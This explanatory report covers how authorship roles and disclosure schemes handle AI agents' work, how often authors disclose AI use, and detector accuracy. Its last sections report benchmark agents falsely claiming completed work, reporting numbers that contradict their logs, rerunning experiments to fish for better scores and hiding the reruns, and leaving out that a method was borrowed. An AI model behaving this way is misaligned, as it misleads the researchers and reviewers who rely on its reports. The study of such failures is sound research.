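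Surveys have also uncovered honorary authors, who are named on a paper but did too little to qualify. The review *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled 15 surveys that asked 5,111 researchers what their co-authors had done on a particular paper. The surveyors compared the answers with ICMJE's conditions for authorship and found honorary authorship at an average rate of 51%, though the rates varied a great deal between surveys. Still, researchers seem willing to admit that a colleague did little when the answer can't get the colleague removed from the paper.

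Both ways of working out who did what would probably fail with an AI agent. If it drafts a paper in the researcher's folder, it will tend to use the researcher's macros, and if it changes code through the researcher's account, the repository will record the researcher's name.

### When a model did the formal analysis

In the first section's imaginary project, an agent compared the models' exam scores, overall and by branch of medicine. The researcher who signs the paper will probably claim the role of formal analysis, since it would look odd if nobody had done any. This isn't plainly dishonest, because a scientist who runs a regression in a statistics package gets credit for the formal analysis, and nobody thinks the package should. Hosseini and colleagues even give applying AI models to predict outcomes as an example of the role's tasks.

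A scientist who uses a statistics package chooses the regression and can explain why. When a researcher uses an agent, a reader of the contribution statement can't tell whether "formal analysis" means that the researcher specified every comparison and the agent typed the code, or that the agent chose the comparisons and the researcher read the result.

CRediT also links people to roles in the paper as a whole, not to particular claims. If three authors share the formal analysis role, a reader who doubts the 81% in the abstract can't tell which of them to ask, or whether an AI agent produced that number.

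Now that databases include contributor roles, misleading roles will reach more people. A search for papers on which a researcher did the methodology will also return papers that credit the researcher with an agent's work. Hosseini and colleagues hope that institutions and funders will use the data to evaluate people's contributions. That would be useful, but it would also give researchers a reason to claim roles that a model performed.

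CRediT was a poor fit for contributors other than individuals well before AI agents. In 2016 *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* pointed out that the list had no role for instigating a study, owning its data or marketing the product. It also asked whether statements should credit companies as well as people. Even if a statement had named every DesignWrite writer, doctors would not have learned from it that the articles were Wyeth's idea.

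In 2025, several people central to developing CRediT argued in *Nature* that its types of contribution needed updating and extending. A 2026 reply, *The Contributor Role Taxonomy tool must serve to record extent of authorship*, agreed that CRediT had made authorship more transparent but called for it to record how much each person did, as well as what kind of work they did.

The reply's argument is stronger for papers written with agents. The researcher and the agent may both have done some formal analysis, and readers want to know how much of it the researcher did. The existing labels of lead, equal and supporting don't show this. They compare people only with each other, so a researcher who was the only human involved could fairly be called the lead after 20 minutes' work.

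Neither change is likely to come soon. Hosseini and colleagues, writing for the committee that maintains CRediT, accept that the roles need an update and cite AI as one reason. But they say a revision would take coordination and resources that are currently unavailable, and that too many new roles would make the list harder to use across disciplines.

Adding an AI system to a list of contributors might suggest that it can take responsibility for its part. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, says the scientists who use an agent should instead oversee it, disclose accurately what it contributed, and answer questions about the work. Several groups have designed separate schemes for disclosing what an AI contributed.

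### A draft world standard for AI disclosure

The broadest of these comes from a team convened by the World Conferences on Research Integrity, a series of international meetings. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) set out the team's proposals in July for a second round of public consultation, which ran until October. The backers include STM, an association of publishers, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (STM, *AI disclosure in research*). The proposals could still change. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues wrote on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that they planned to spend late 2026 and early 2027 refining a draft "Vancouver Standard".

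The standard would apply to every kind of AI tool and agent, but only in peer-reviewed articles. Authors would have to disclose any use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise has a substantive influence on the research or the report of it. The test would be whether a reader or reviewer in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand or trust the work. If AI made a decision that an expert would normally make, the use counts even if a person later validated the result. Many small uses can also add up to a substantive one. Spellchecking and formatting generally don't count. The team rejected a numerical threshold because there is no agreed way to calculate what proportion of a result AI influenced.

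Authors can apply this test fairly easily to a chatbot's advice, because they read the advice before taking it. They may find it harder with an agent's work. A researcher who hands over an afternoon of data cleaning might call the work minor without knowing that the agent threw out 40 awkward measurements.

Weaver and colleagues propose 18 task categories for uses above the threshold. The table matches them approximately with the nearest CRediT roles. This matching is not part of either scheme.

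| CRediT role | Nearest AI tasks in the draft |
|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Idea generation; hypothesis development |
| Methodology | Study or experiment design; data collection methodology; data analysis plan |
| Investigation | Literature search; literature summarization; data collection; data creation |
| Software | Generating, refining or auditing code |
| Data curation | Cleaning, preprocessing or auditing data |
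| Formal analysis | Quantitative data analysis; qualitative data analysis |
| Visualization | Data visualization; figure or image generation |
| Writing – original draft | Drafting the manuscript or abstract; translation |
| Writing – review and editing | Editing or rewriting |
| Validation | None |
| Supervision | None |
| Project administration, resources, funding acquisition | None |

Weaver and colleagues deliberately left out project management and funding, because AI use there is unlikely to affect what a paper reports. The lack of clear counterparts to the validation and supervision roles matters more. One agent can rerun another's experiment to check the result, or divide a project among several other agents, but neither task has an obvious place on the list, which includes auditing only for code and data. In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, slides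 from a May conference, Weaver, Perkins and Seghers (2026) do recognise that naming one chatbot is not enough when agents select other agents.

The list also has no category for choosing which results to report, although this choice shaped the imaginary agent's paper more than anything else the agent did. An author could mention it under quantitative data analysis, but nothing in the list would prompt them to.

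The consultation leaves open where in the article the disclosure should go. If authors describe AI in the methods section, as they would any other tool, readers learn about each use in context but may have to search the whole paper to find them all. A separate statement is easier to find and to compare across papers, but it singles AI out and may encourage authors to comply without explaining much. Authors could also do both, which seems best for work done largely by an agent, because a methods section has no natural place for the hypotheses that the agent considered and dropped.

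Weaver and colleagues also asked whether journals should require a statement from authors with nothing to disclose. At present, a paper with no disclosure could mean that the authors:

- used no AI
- used it only in ways they thought too minor to mention
- used it substantively and kept quiet
- never considered the question

The proposed "null" statement would read: "The authors did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure." Journals already require something similar for conflicts of interest. The objections are that it would put a new burden on authors and reviewers, might stigmatise AI, and could look outdated once everyone uses it. A required statement would at least make every author consider the question, and an editor can act on a false declaration more easily than on silence. It would be less use against an author who honestly misjudged what was substantive. (How often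 authors disclose at all is the subject of the next section.)

The hardest part of the draft concerns what the humans checked. One option is a general sentence in which the authors take full responsibility for the work, but critics reply that authors already confirm this when they submit a paper. Another option is to describe the checking. The vaguest sample wording is "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content." A much more specific one is a statement that a named author has rerun every analysis with established scripts and compared the results with the raw data.

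The specific version is far more useful, partly because it is easier to detect if false. An editor can ask the named author for the output of the rerun, but would hardly know what to request from someone who had "reviewed" everything. Weaver, Perkins and Seghers make a similar distinction in their slides, where the levels of checking rise from accepting responsibility, to inspecting the output, to auditing the process and evidence, to replicating the result. They also suggest that authors list what they could not check, such as actions an agent took without logging them.

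Some of the people consulted think documenting all this would be too much work. The team therefore asked whether authors should put the details in the paper, deposit them in a repository, share them on request, or keep them only in case of an investigation. It also asked how desirable it would be for authors to disclose whether they had kept prompts and logs.

### GAIDeT and AID

Much of the draft's structure comes from two earlier schemes: the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework, which Kari Weaver introduced in 2024, and the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), which Natalia Tsybuliak and three other researchers introduced in 2025. Weaver and Tsybuliak are both on the team. In both schemes, authors pick from a structured set of uses, such as conceptualization or editing, and describe in their own words what the AI did. Both can cover several tools in one project.

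The International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure*, an overview by Weaver and Bert Seghers for the first consultation round, compares this approach with three others. A badge that marks a paper as AI-assisted is quick to read but can't convey what the AI did. The free-form statements that many publishers request are hard to compare. IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit produces consistent statements, but each can cover only one AI tool. Weaver and Seghers found that schemes like AID and GAIDeT avoid most of these problems but require more work from authors. Weaver was judging her own scheme, but the other three approaches do have the drawbacks described.

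The draft differs from the two earlier schemes mainly in scope. It covers every kind of AI, whereas GAIDeT is for generative AI, but it is limited to journal articles, while AID is meant for research, professional and creative work. GAIDeT's sample wording does state explicitly that the authors, not the tools, are responsible for the final manuscript. All three schemes record the tasks for which authors used AI, but none links a task to the claims that came out of it.

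### One paper described in two ways

Suppose that the imaginary paper on cleaned training data has a second author, the head of the laboratory, who paid for the computing and commented on the draft. Its CRediT statement might read:

> Researcher: conceptualization, methodology, software, data curation, investigation, formal analysis, writing – original draft. Head of laboratory: funding acquisition, resources, supervision, writing – review and editing.

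The researcher typed three sentences of instructions, read the draft and rewrote the abstract. Conceptualization fairly describes those instructions, but the agent did most of what the other six roles cover. A reader would see nothing unusual in the list of roles and would picture a researcher who had spent months on the project.

A conscientious disclosure that uses the draft's categories is much more informative:

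> The authors used an AI agent (model and version given) for literature search and summarization, hypothesis development, experiment design, the data analysis plan, code generation, data cleaning, data collection, quantitative data analysis and drafting the manuscript. The researcher compared every number in the abstract with the result files. Neither author read all of the code.

The reviewer now knows that an agent did nearly everything, and that the code deserves a careful look. But there are still questions that neither statement answers:

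- Did the researcher or the agent choose the exam, and what else did they consider?
- Did the agent drop the other five hypotheses before or after it had seen any results?
- How many runs did the agent start, and why does the paper report six?
- Why does the scoring script skip blank answers, and had the agent seen any scores when it wrote that line?
- How many comparisons did the agent make before it settled on pharmacology?
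- Which run produced each number in the tables?
- Which sentences in the rest of the paper did the researcher check, and against what?

The authors could answer some of these questions in a longer disclosure, if they knew the answers. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that researchers may be unable to reconstruct exactly how they used AI. Matching each number to the run that produced it requires a record for each claim, which no list of tasks provides.

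Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, recommends that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped. Such a record would probably have captured the choice of exam and the five dropped hypotheses, because an attentive researcher would have recognised both as decisions. It would have been less likely to capture the change to the scoring script, because the agent made that change to fix a crash, and a researcher who never saw the crash would have had nothing to write down.

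## How often authors disclose AI use

In most fields, nearly all papers still come without a disclosure of AI use. He and Bu (2026), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in *PNAS*, studied whether journals' rules make a difference. In January 2025, they checked 5,114 journals, all from the most cited quarter of their fields, and found that about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu then estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. AI text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

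A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76, about 0.1%, that disclosed using AI to help with the writing. A keyword search picked out passages that mentioned AI tools, and a language model classified each passage by whether it disclosed such help. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI text for every one that disclosed it.

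This doesn't prove the policies were useless, because some may have been too new to affect the papers. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and papers take months to appear. Still, journals with a policy published two-thirds of the 76 papers, roughly their share of all the journals.

The count also leaves out passages about AI use in the research itself, because He and Bu wanted only disclosures about writing. An author who wrote the paper without AI but disclosed that an AI agent had run the whole analysis would have counted as not disclosing AI use.

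### Why other studies find higher rates

Since April 2024, BMJ Group has required authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) counted the disclosures in 25,114 submissions to 49 journals. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) searched a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including paywalled ones. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) searched astronomy preprints, and *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) searched economics working papers. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) looked at two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP.

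| Study | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Journal articles in all fields, published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy preprints, 2025 | 0.81% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to BMJ journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Fourie | Economics working papers, July to October 2026 | About 20% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
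| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

The rates differ partly because they were measured at different times. He and Bu's figure averages over 2023, when hardly anyone disclosed, while Fourie's is from this autumn. But timing can't explain why the rate at ICLR was 17 times the rate in engineering journals at about the same date. Computer scientists may use AI more and be more willing to disclose it.

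Disclosure rates also seem to depend heavily on how the journal or conference asks. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP's submission checklist had a place to disclose it. In engineering, 79 of the 98 articles with a disclosure came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. In 2025, 7.0% of its articles had one, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar suggests that this also explains much of He and Bu's low rate, because they could download mostly open-access copies, which leave out many of Elsevier's articles.

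Disclosure of AI use may be about as common at the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) as at BMJ. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of AACR authors disclosed their AI use, although disclosure was mandatory. This is presumably a share of the authors who had used AI, whereas BMJ's 5.7% is a share of all manuscripts. A detector found AI text in 23% of the abstracts that AACR journals received in 2024. If a quarter of those authors disclosed it, just under 6% of all manuscripts would have had a disclosure.

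Most of these disclosures concern language. According to the conference abstract of the BMJ study, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, authors reported using AI to improve the writing in 87% of the 1,431 manuscripts with a disclosure, to collect or analyse data in 44 manuscripts, and to write code in 15. AI very likely wrote code for more than 15 of the 25,114 medical papers in 2024.

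At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosures mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned code. Yet when Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which uses most need disclosing, editing came near the bottom, and generating synthetic data and proposing hypotheses came near the top. Respondents also thought disclosure mattered more when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it only loosely. The journal editor telescoper has found that even authors who declare their use of language models understate it.

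### Estimating AI use from word counts

Working out how many authors use AI without disclosing it requires knowing how many use it at all. Most estimates again rely on words that suggest AI use. In engineering abstracts from 2023 to 2025, for instance, Cokyasar found "underscore" 24 times as often as its earlier trend predicted.

Even a very ordinary word can give a minimum. Kobak uses the example of "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, when the trend from 2018 to 2022 pointed to 33%. The calculation is:

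> share of abstracts with AI help ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here the formula gives 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. This is a minimum because the formula assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains "these". If only some do, the same rise requires more AI-assisted abstracts.

Kobak next counts papers that contain at least one word from a long list. Nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain one, so the minimum estimate comes close to the true share of AI-assisted papers. For full biomedical papers published in 2025, that estimate is 77%.

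Siler's 2026 estimate for papers published in 2025 is lower, at 57%. Kobak considers it too low because Siler's method assumes that human and AI-assisted papers never use the marker words at the same rate, and some do. Siler also covered several disciplines, so the two estimates could differ even if both are right.

He and Bu used a third method, which Liang, Zhang and colleagues had applied to over a million papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025). It treats the words in a large set of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing, and finds the proportions that fit best. The method requires samples of AI writing, and its estimate depends on which model and prompts produced them. Kobak points to two studies of this type that estimated 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts. He and Bu's ratio of 40 to one implies that about 17% of papers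 showed signs of AI text in early 2025. If the true share was nearer to Kobak's own estimate, their ratio greatly understates how many authors did not disclose their AI use.

But Kobak's method may overestimate AI use in full papers. When Saad and Ting applied the same arithmetic to neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" in astronomy papers, it indicated that 51% of the papers had AI help. This happened because papers have become longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Kobak also ran the calculation on extracts of equal length, which avoids the problem. Those extracts gave the figure of 68% for Discussion sections, so a majority of biomedical papers probably did have some AI help by the end of 2025.

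Saad and Ting instead measure how often the words occur relative to a paper's length, using 392 papers that disclose AI use as examples of assisted writing. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI help, or as many as 80% under other assumptions about how the language would have changed without AI. That is about 66 papers with signs of AI use for each one that discloses it.

Surveys of researchers also give high figures, ranging from 28% to 76% in those that AlFayyad and colleagues compared with BMJ's 5.7%. In an August 2025 Wiley survey cited by Cokyasar, 84% of 2,430 researchers said they used AI tools in their work. But someone who used a chatbot once to plan a talk could answer yes and have nothing to disclose in a paper.

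The gap between use and disclosure is large, but not all undisclosed use breaks the rules. A model that tidies two paragraphs can add the word "underscore", and under many rules, including the draft standard, the authors might not have to disclose that they used it.

### Detectors for a single paper

Counting words can detect AI use only across thousands of papers. People wrote "underscore" before ChatGPT and still do, so finding it in one paper doesn't show that an AI wrote the text. Detectors for individual papers are classifiers trained on text known to be written by people and text known to be written by AI. They score each new text, and the user sets the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

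Good detectors seldom flag human writing as AI-generated. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested the detector AACR uses on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT came out. It wrongly flagged 40, or 0.22%. AACR journals receive about 12,000 manuscripts a year, so at that rate they would wrongly suspect at most about 26 authors a year.

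Detectors miss AI text more often than they flag human text. unslop (2026), which sells a detector, reports that its product catches 85% of AI-written academic text at a setting that flags 0.4% of human papers. Results can be much worse on real papers, where people and models have both worked on the text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) tested a detector that flagged only 40% of the papers in *JAMA Network Open* whose authors said they had used a language model. Some of those authors may have used it too lightly to reach the detector's threshold of 10% of the text.

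*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* ran a detector on papers from 13 major journals and found an AI-written passage in 12.4% of those published in 2025. Kobak's figure of 77%, based on word counts, also includes papers in which a model only changed some of the wording. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between detectors and word counts.

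These error rates may not hold for long. Researchers measure false alarms on papers from before ChatGPT because nobody can be sure that people wrote the newer ones. Since then, people have read a lot of AI prose and may have begun to write like it. Others avoid marker words, which are more common in AI prose. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used these words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026.

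### Why a detector can't replace a record

Even a perfect detector could only identify who wrote the sentences. If the researcher in the imaginary project had thrown away the agent's draft and written the paper by hand, the detector would have found nothing, even though the agent picked six of the 60 runs and chose to report pharmacology. An editor wouldn't learn much from a flag either, since Evanko and Di Natale acknowledge that their analysis couldn't separate text that AI wrote from text that it translated or edited.

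The best evidence on how often authors disclose AI use comes from Fourie, who ran an AI detector on economics papers and compared the results with the authors' disclosures. The detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers whose authors disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the flagged papers had a disclosure. Flags and disclosures coincided only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

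The likely reason is that these economists, unlike BMJ's authors, mostly disclosed AI's help with the research. About four in five of the disclosures mentioned work such as coding, preparing data or analysis, which doesn't change the prose of an introduction.

Fourie also looked for traces of AI in the analysis itself. Language models may tend to suggest particular statistical corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, so these might have become more common in papers where AI did the analysis. They turned out to be too rare and too noisy to be of any use. (Fourie's own acknowledgements name three models, one of which drafted the text.)

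### Why authors stay silent

Many authors can't easily tell what they are supposed to disclose. Of 65 leading computer science conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked, 35 had a disclosure policy, mostly borrowed from one of four professional societies. None of the four specifies what details a disclosure should contain, and two give little guidance on when to make one. IOP Publishing only encourages authors to be "transparent" about AI, according to Physics World. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (2026) notes that editors of these journals also report few disclosures and unclear rules.

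AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) are clearer. They tell authors to describe any AI used in the study under Methods, and to add a sentence at the end disclosing any AI that produced text. This at least makes authors think about AI use in the research separately from AI use in the writing.

Other authors understand the rule but don't think it should apply to them. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which the reasons for not disclosing AI use included researchers' own judgment that the use was appropriate and a feeling that using AI had become normal.

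Another possible explanation for not disclosing AI use is stigma, which Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* put in its headline. He and Bu suggest that authors expect editors and reviewers to doubt their originality or judge the paper more harshly. AACR journals rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review substantially more often than other manuscripts. That may be because people with weak papers use AI more, but this possibility won't reassure an author deciding what to disclose.

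Experiments suggest that the fear of disclosing AI use is partly justified. He and Bu cite work by Schilke and Reimann (2025) on how disclosing AI use erodes trust. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses a study in which disclosure led non-experts to think less of the researcher and to expect worse work. The participants learned that the researcher had used AI, but not whether anyone had checked the output. Editors and reviewers might react differently.

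Another experiment, by Akpinar and colleagues (2026), had more encouraging results. As Mohapatra and Pruthi describe it, participants read research abstracts labelled with different amounts of human and AI work. They rated human-written abstracts edited by AI as the clearest, and trusted abstracts written entirely by AI the least. When an abstract had no label, participants speculated about its origin. Labels ended this speculation and increased trust.

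These findings are compatible if the penalty depends on what the author admits to. Admitting to some editing may do an author no harm, or even help, while admitting that AI did most of the work does serious harm. This is bad for oversight because the authors whose disclosures matter most have the strongest reason to keep quiet, or to call an agent's work "language editing".

Disclosing even innocent AI use can hurt an author. An author who mentions using AI for translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language, and some reviewers will hold that against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers until the review is over.

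### Pressure to disclose

Failing to disclose AI use has also become riskier, both before and after publication. When He and Bu collected the policies again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. That year the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, issued new retraction guidelines that cover undisclosed AI involvement.

An editor who wants to apply this must first find out that the author used AI. A detector's score is poor grounds for a retraction, since the author may only have had help with grammar. Kobak estimates that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had AI help, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries, so editors who relied on detectors would mostly catch people writing in a second language. Evidence that anyone can check, such as a reference to a paper that does not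 exist, is better grounds.

The penalty for undisclosed AI use should also depend on what the AI did. A journal retracted the Roundup review because nobody could say whose judgement it contained, and the same argument could apply to a paper whose analysis came from an undisclosed AI agent. Retracting a sound experiment because an AI corrected the prose would make little sense.

Rules without much enforcement may work only briefly. AACR banned AI in peer review in late 2023, and Evanko and Di Natale found that AI text in reviewers' comments fell sharply that quarter and then started rising again.

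Disclosure can also help authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that if a detector wrongly suggests that AI wrote a paper, a statement made at submission is some evidence of what the authors used it for. The statement is better evidence if the authors wrote it about their own paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, and a detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. According to the statement, a language model polished the prose and had no part in the ideas, the experimental design or the data analysis. That may be true of all 95 papers, but a reviewer who doubted it would need to see records of how the authors did the work.

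## Errors and false claims in papers written by AI agents

Reviewers seldom get the code, result files and logs behind a paper. Lee, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) released them for *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers, so anyone can compare a paper's claims with what the agent did.

Ten scientists, nearly all current or former researchers at US national laboratories, set the 15 problems. Each problem was a follow-up to one of the scientist's own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they thought good work on them would merit publication. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a particular quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the scientist's conditions for success.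 They could search the internet and had no deadline. The team relaunched any agent that stopped before finishing, for up to five rounds.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, then graded each submission on its integrity, its completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard. It graded integrity separately from the science, so an honest paper with disappointing results could pass on integrity. The judge looked for problems such as numbers that did not trace to the logs and methods that did not match the code. The agents knew all of these rules from their instructions.

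### Why 114 of the 135 papers failed

No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons for failure, which often occurred together, were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of work the agent had not done (68).

| Agent | Passed integrity check (of 15) | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work |
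|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A paper had to pass every item on the check, but this strictness explains little of the spread between agents. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, which in practice allows about one failure, 13 papers by GPT-6-Astra passed, as did nine each by GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents still had no passes. These rates may soon be out of date. When every item was required, Claude Opus 5.5 had four passes and Opus 5 had none, while GPT-6-Astra had nearly twice as many as GPT-5.6-Sol.

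Blatant cheating was rare. The judge found only two papers that presented a number written into the code as if the code had computed it. Most failures were more mundane. One paper claimed 400 epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten repeats with different random seeds when the agent had run nine.

Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions to see how such errors happen, and found that in 58 an agent had accepted its own checks too readily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its script for launching the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second script to check that every run had finished, which took its list of expected runs from the first. Because the four missing runs weren't on that list, the second script reported 41 of 41 runs complete,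 and the agent's later reviews missed them too.

More time would probably not have helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically spent 19.5 hours on a paper and GPT-6-Astra spent 1.3 hours. For any one agent, the papers that took longer were no better or worse than the rest.

Although the agents had been told to keep records, required files were also missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. These files included logs for each repeat of an experiment and a plan with a timestamp to show that the agent had written it before seeing any results.

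### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used the files from *Into the Unknown* to separate numbers that the agents seemed to have invented from numbers that belonged to something else. Earlier work often did not make this distinction. For example, Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, that found "fabricated or invalidated" results in roughly 80% of its coding tasks.

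They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for their sources by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. They traced 158 of the results to the right place in the agent's files. The other 53 were unsupported. Of those, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the files only as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear at all. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the team's automatic checker had already traced. After adjusting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

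In one paper, the number reported as an average over three seeds was the result for a single seed. In another, the number reported as the new method's error was a standard deviation from a different run.

A third paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method. Fidelity measures how closely one quantum state matches another, and 1 is a perfect match. In the agent's files, 0.9992 is the fidelity of an unconstrained baseline, the simpler version that the paper compared its method with. If the files also contain the new method's result, an author can correct the paper in minutes. Developers could prevent most such mistakes by having software copy numbers from the result files into the paper instead of having the model retype them.

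Suppose instead that the new method's run had crashed and the agent had made up the 0.9992. The files would hold no correct value, so the authors would have to rerun the experiment or withdraw the claim. An editor would also have good reason to doubt the paper's other numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat fabrication as a matter of intent that calls for sanctions. That approach suits human scientists better than agents, because a journal can sanction only the person who signed the paper, who may not have known that the run crashed.

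The estimate of four in five is less reliable than it looks, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one may match something by coincidence. When the team changed reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, 88% of the resulting false values still matched something in the files. The annotators could therefore easily have counted some inventions as misattributions. One paper reported that its method multiplied the count of a certain quantum operation by 1.57, but the only match was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds, which the agent is unlikely to have copied. The 0.9992 is a much more convincing match, because it is a measurement of the same quantity from a closely related run.

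The six missing numbers weren't necessarily made up, either. Some came from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them. Misattribution seems to be common in these papers, but the files can't show how many numbers were made up. The count also leaves out false statements that aren't results, such as the claim to have run ten seeds.

### A second judge

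GPT-6-Astra graded papers that it had written itself, and gave them the best marks. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists who had written the original papers. Each scientist read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups, and GPT-6-Astra's verdicts matched all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. This is reassuring about the scientific grades, but it is little evidence about the integrity grades, because nobody asked the scientists to compare the papers with the logs.

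Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had a model from a rival company, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two models gave the same verdict on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6-Astra passed one.

Both judges found that papers by OpenAI's agents failed the smallest share of integrity items, followed by those by Anthropic's agents, and that papers by open-weight models, which anyone can download, failed the largest share. GPT-6-Astra probably didn't put OpenAI first just because OpenAI made it, since Claude also put OpenAI first. Compared with GPT-6-Astra, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers the difference could be chance.

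The order of the groups therefore seems fairly reliable, but the number of failures does not. Doubling the 21 passes to 42 would also be wrong, because the team had included extra papers that had passed the first time. Nobody has checked which judge was right on the items where they disagreed.

The hand labels have a better claim to be trusted, though both annotators belonged to the research team. On 48 numbers that both labelled independently, they agreed 94% of the time. That figure includes four labels that the first annotator revised after a review, with help from an AI assistant, found that they broke the written rules. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases. (According to the paper's AI disclosure, Claude also helped with the analysis code and the drafting.)

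### Reporting only the best runs

A paper can mislead even when every number in it comes from the right run, as the six runs out of 60 in the imaginary project might have. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two agents that picked out their best runs in InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to refine a language model after its main training. Owen and Bye compared the results with those of SDPO, a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

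Neither agent came close. As they struggled, both began to repeat almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. For example, if scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Fable's method gave no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% when Owen and Bye counted just the legitimate part of the method and compared scores after similar training times.

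Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. The problem was starker with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested later. It had probably learned about SDPO in training, and it got the highest score by building on a partial version of that method. The agent had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", but its write-up never mentioned the method, so a reader would have credited the agent with an idea from somebody else's paper.

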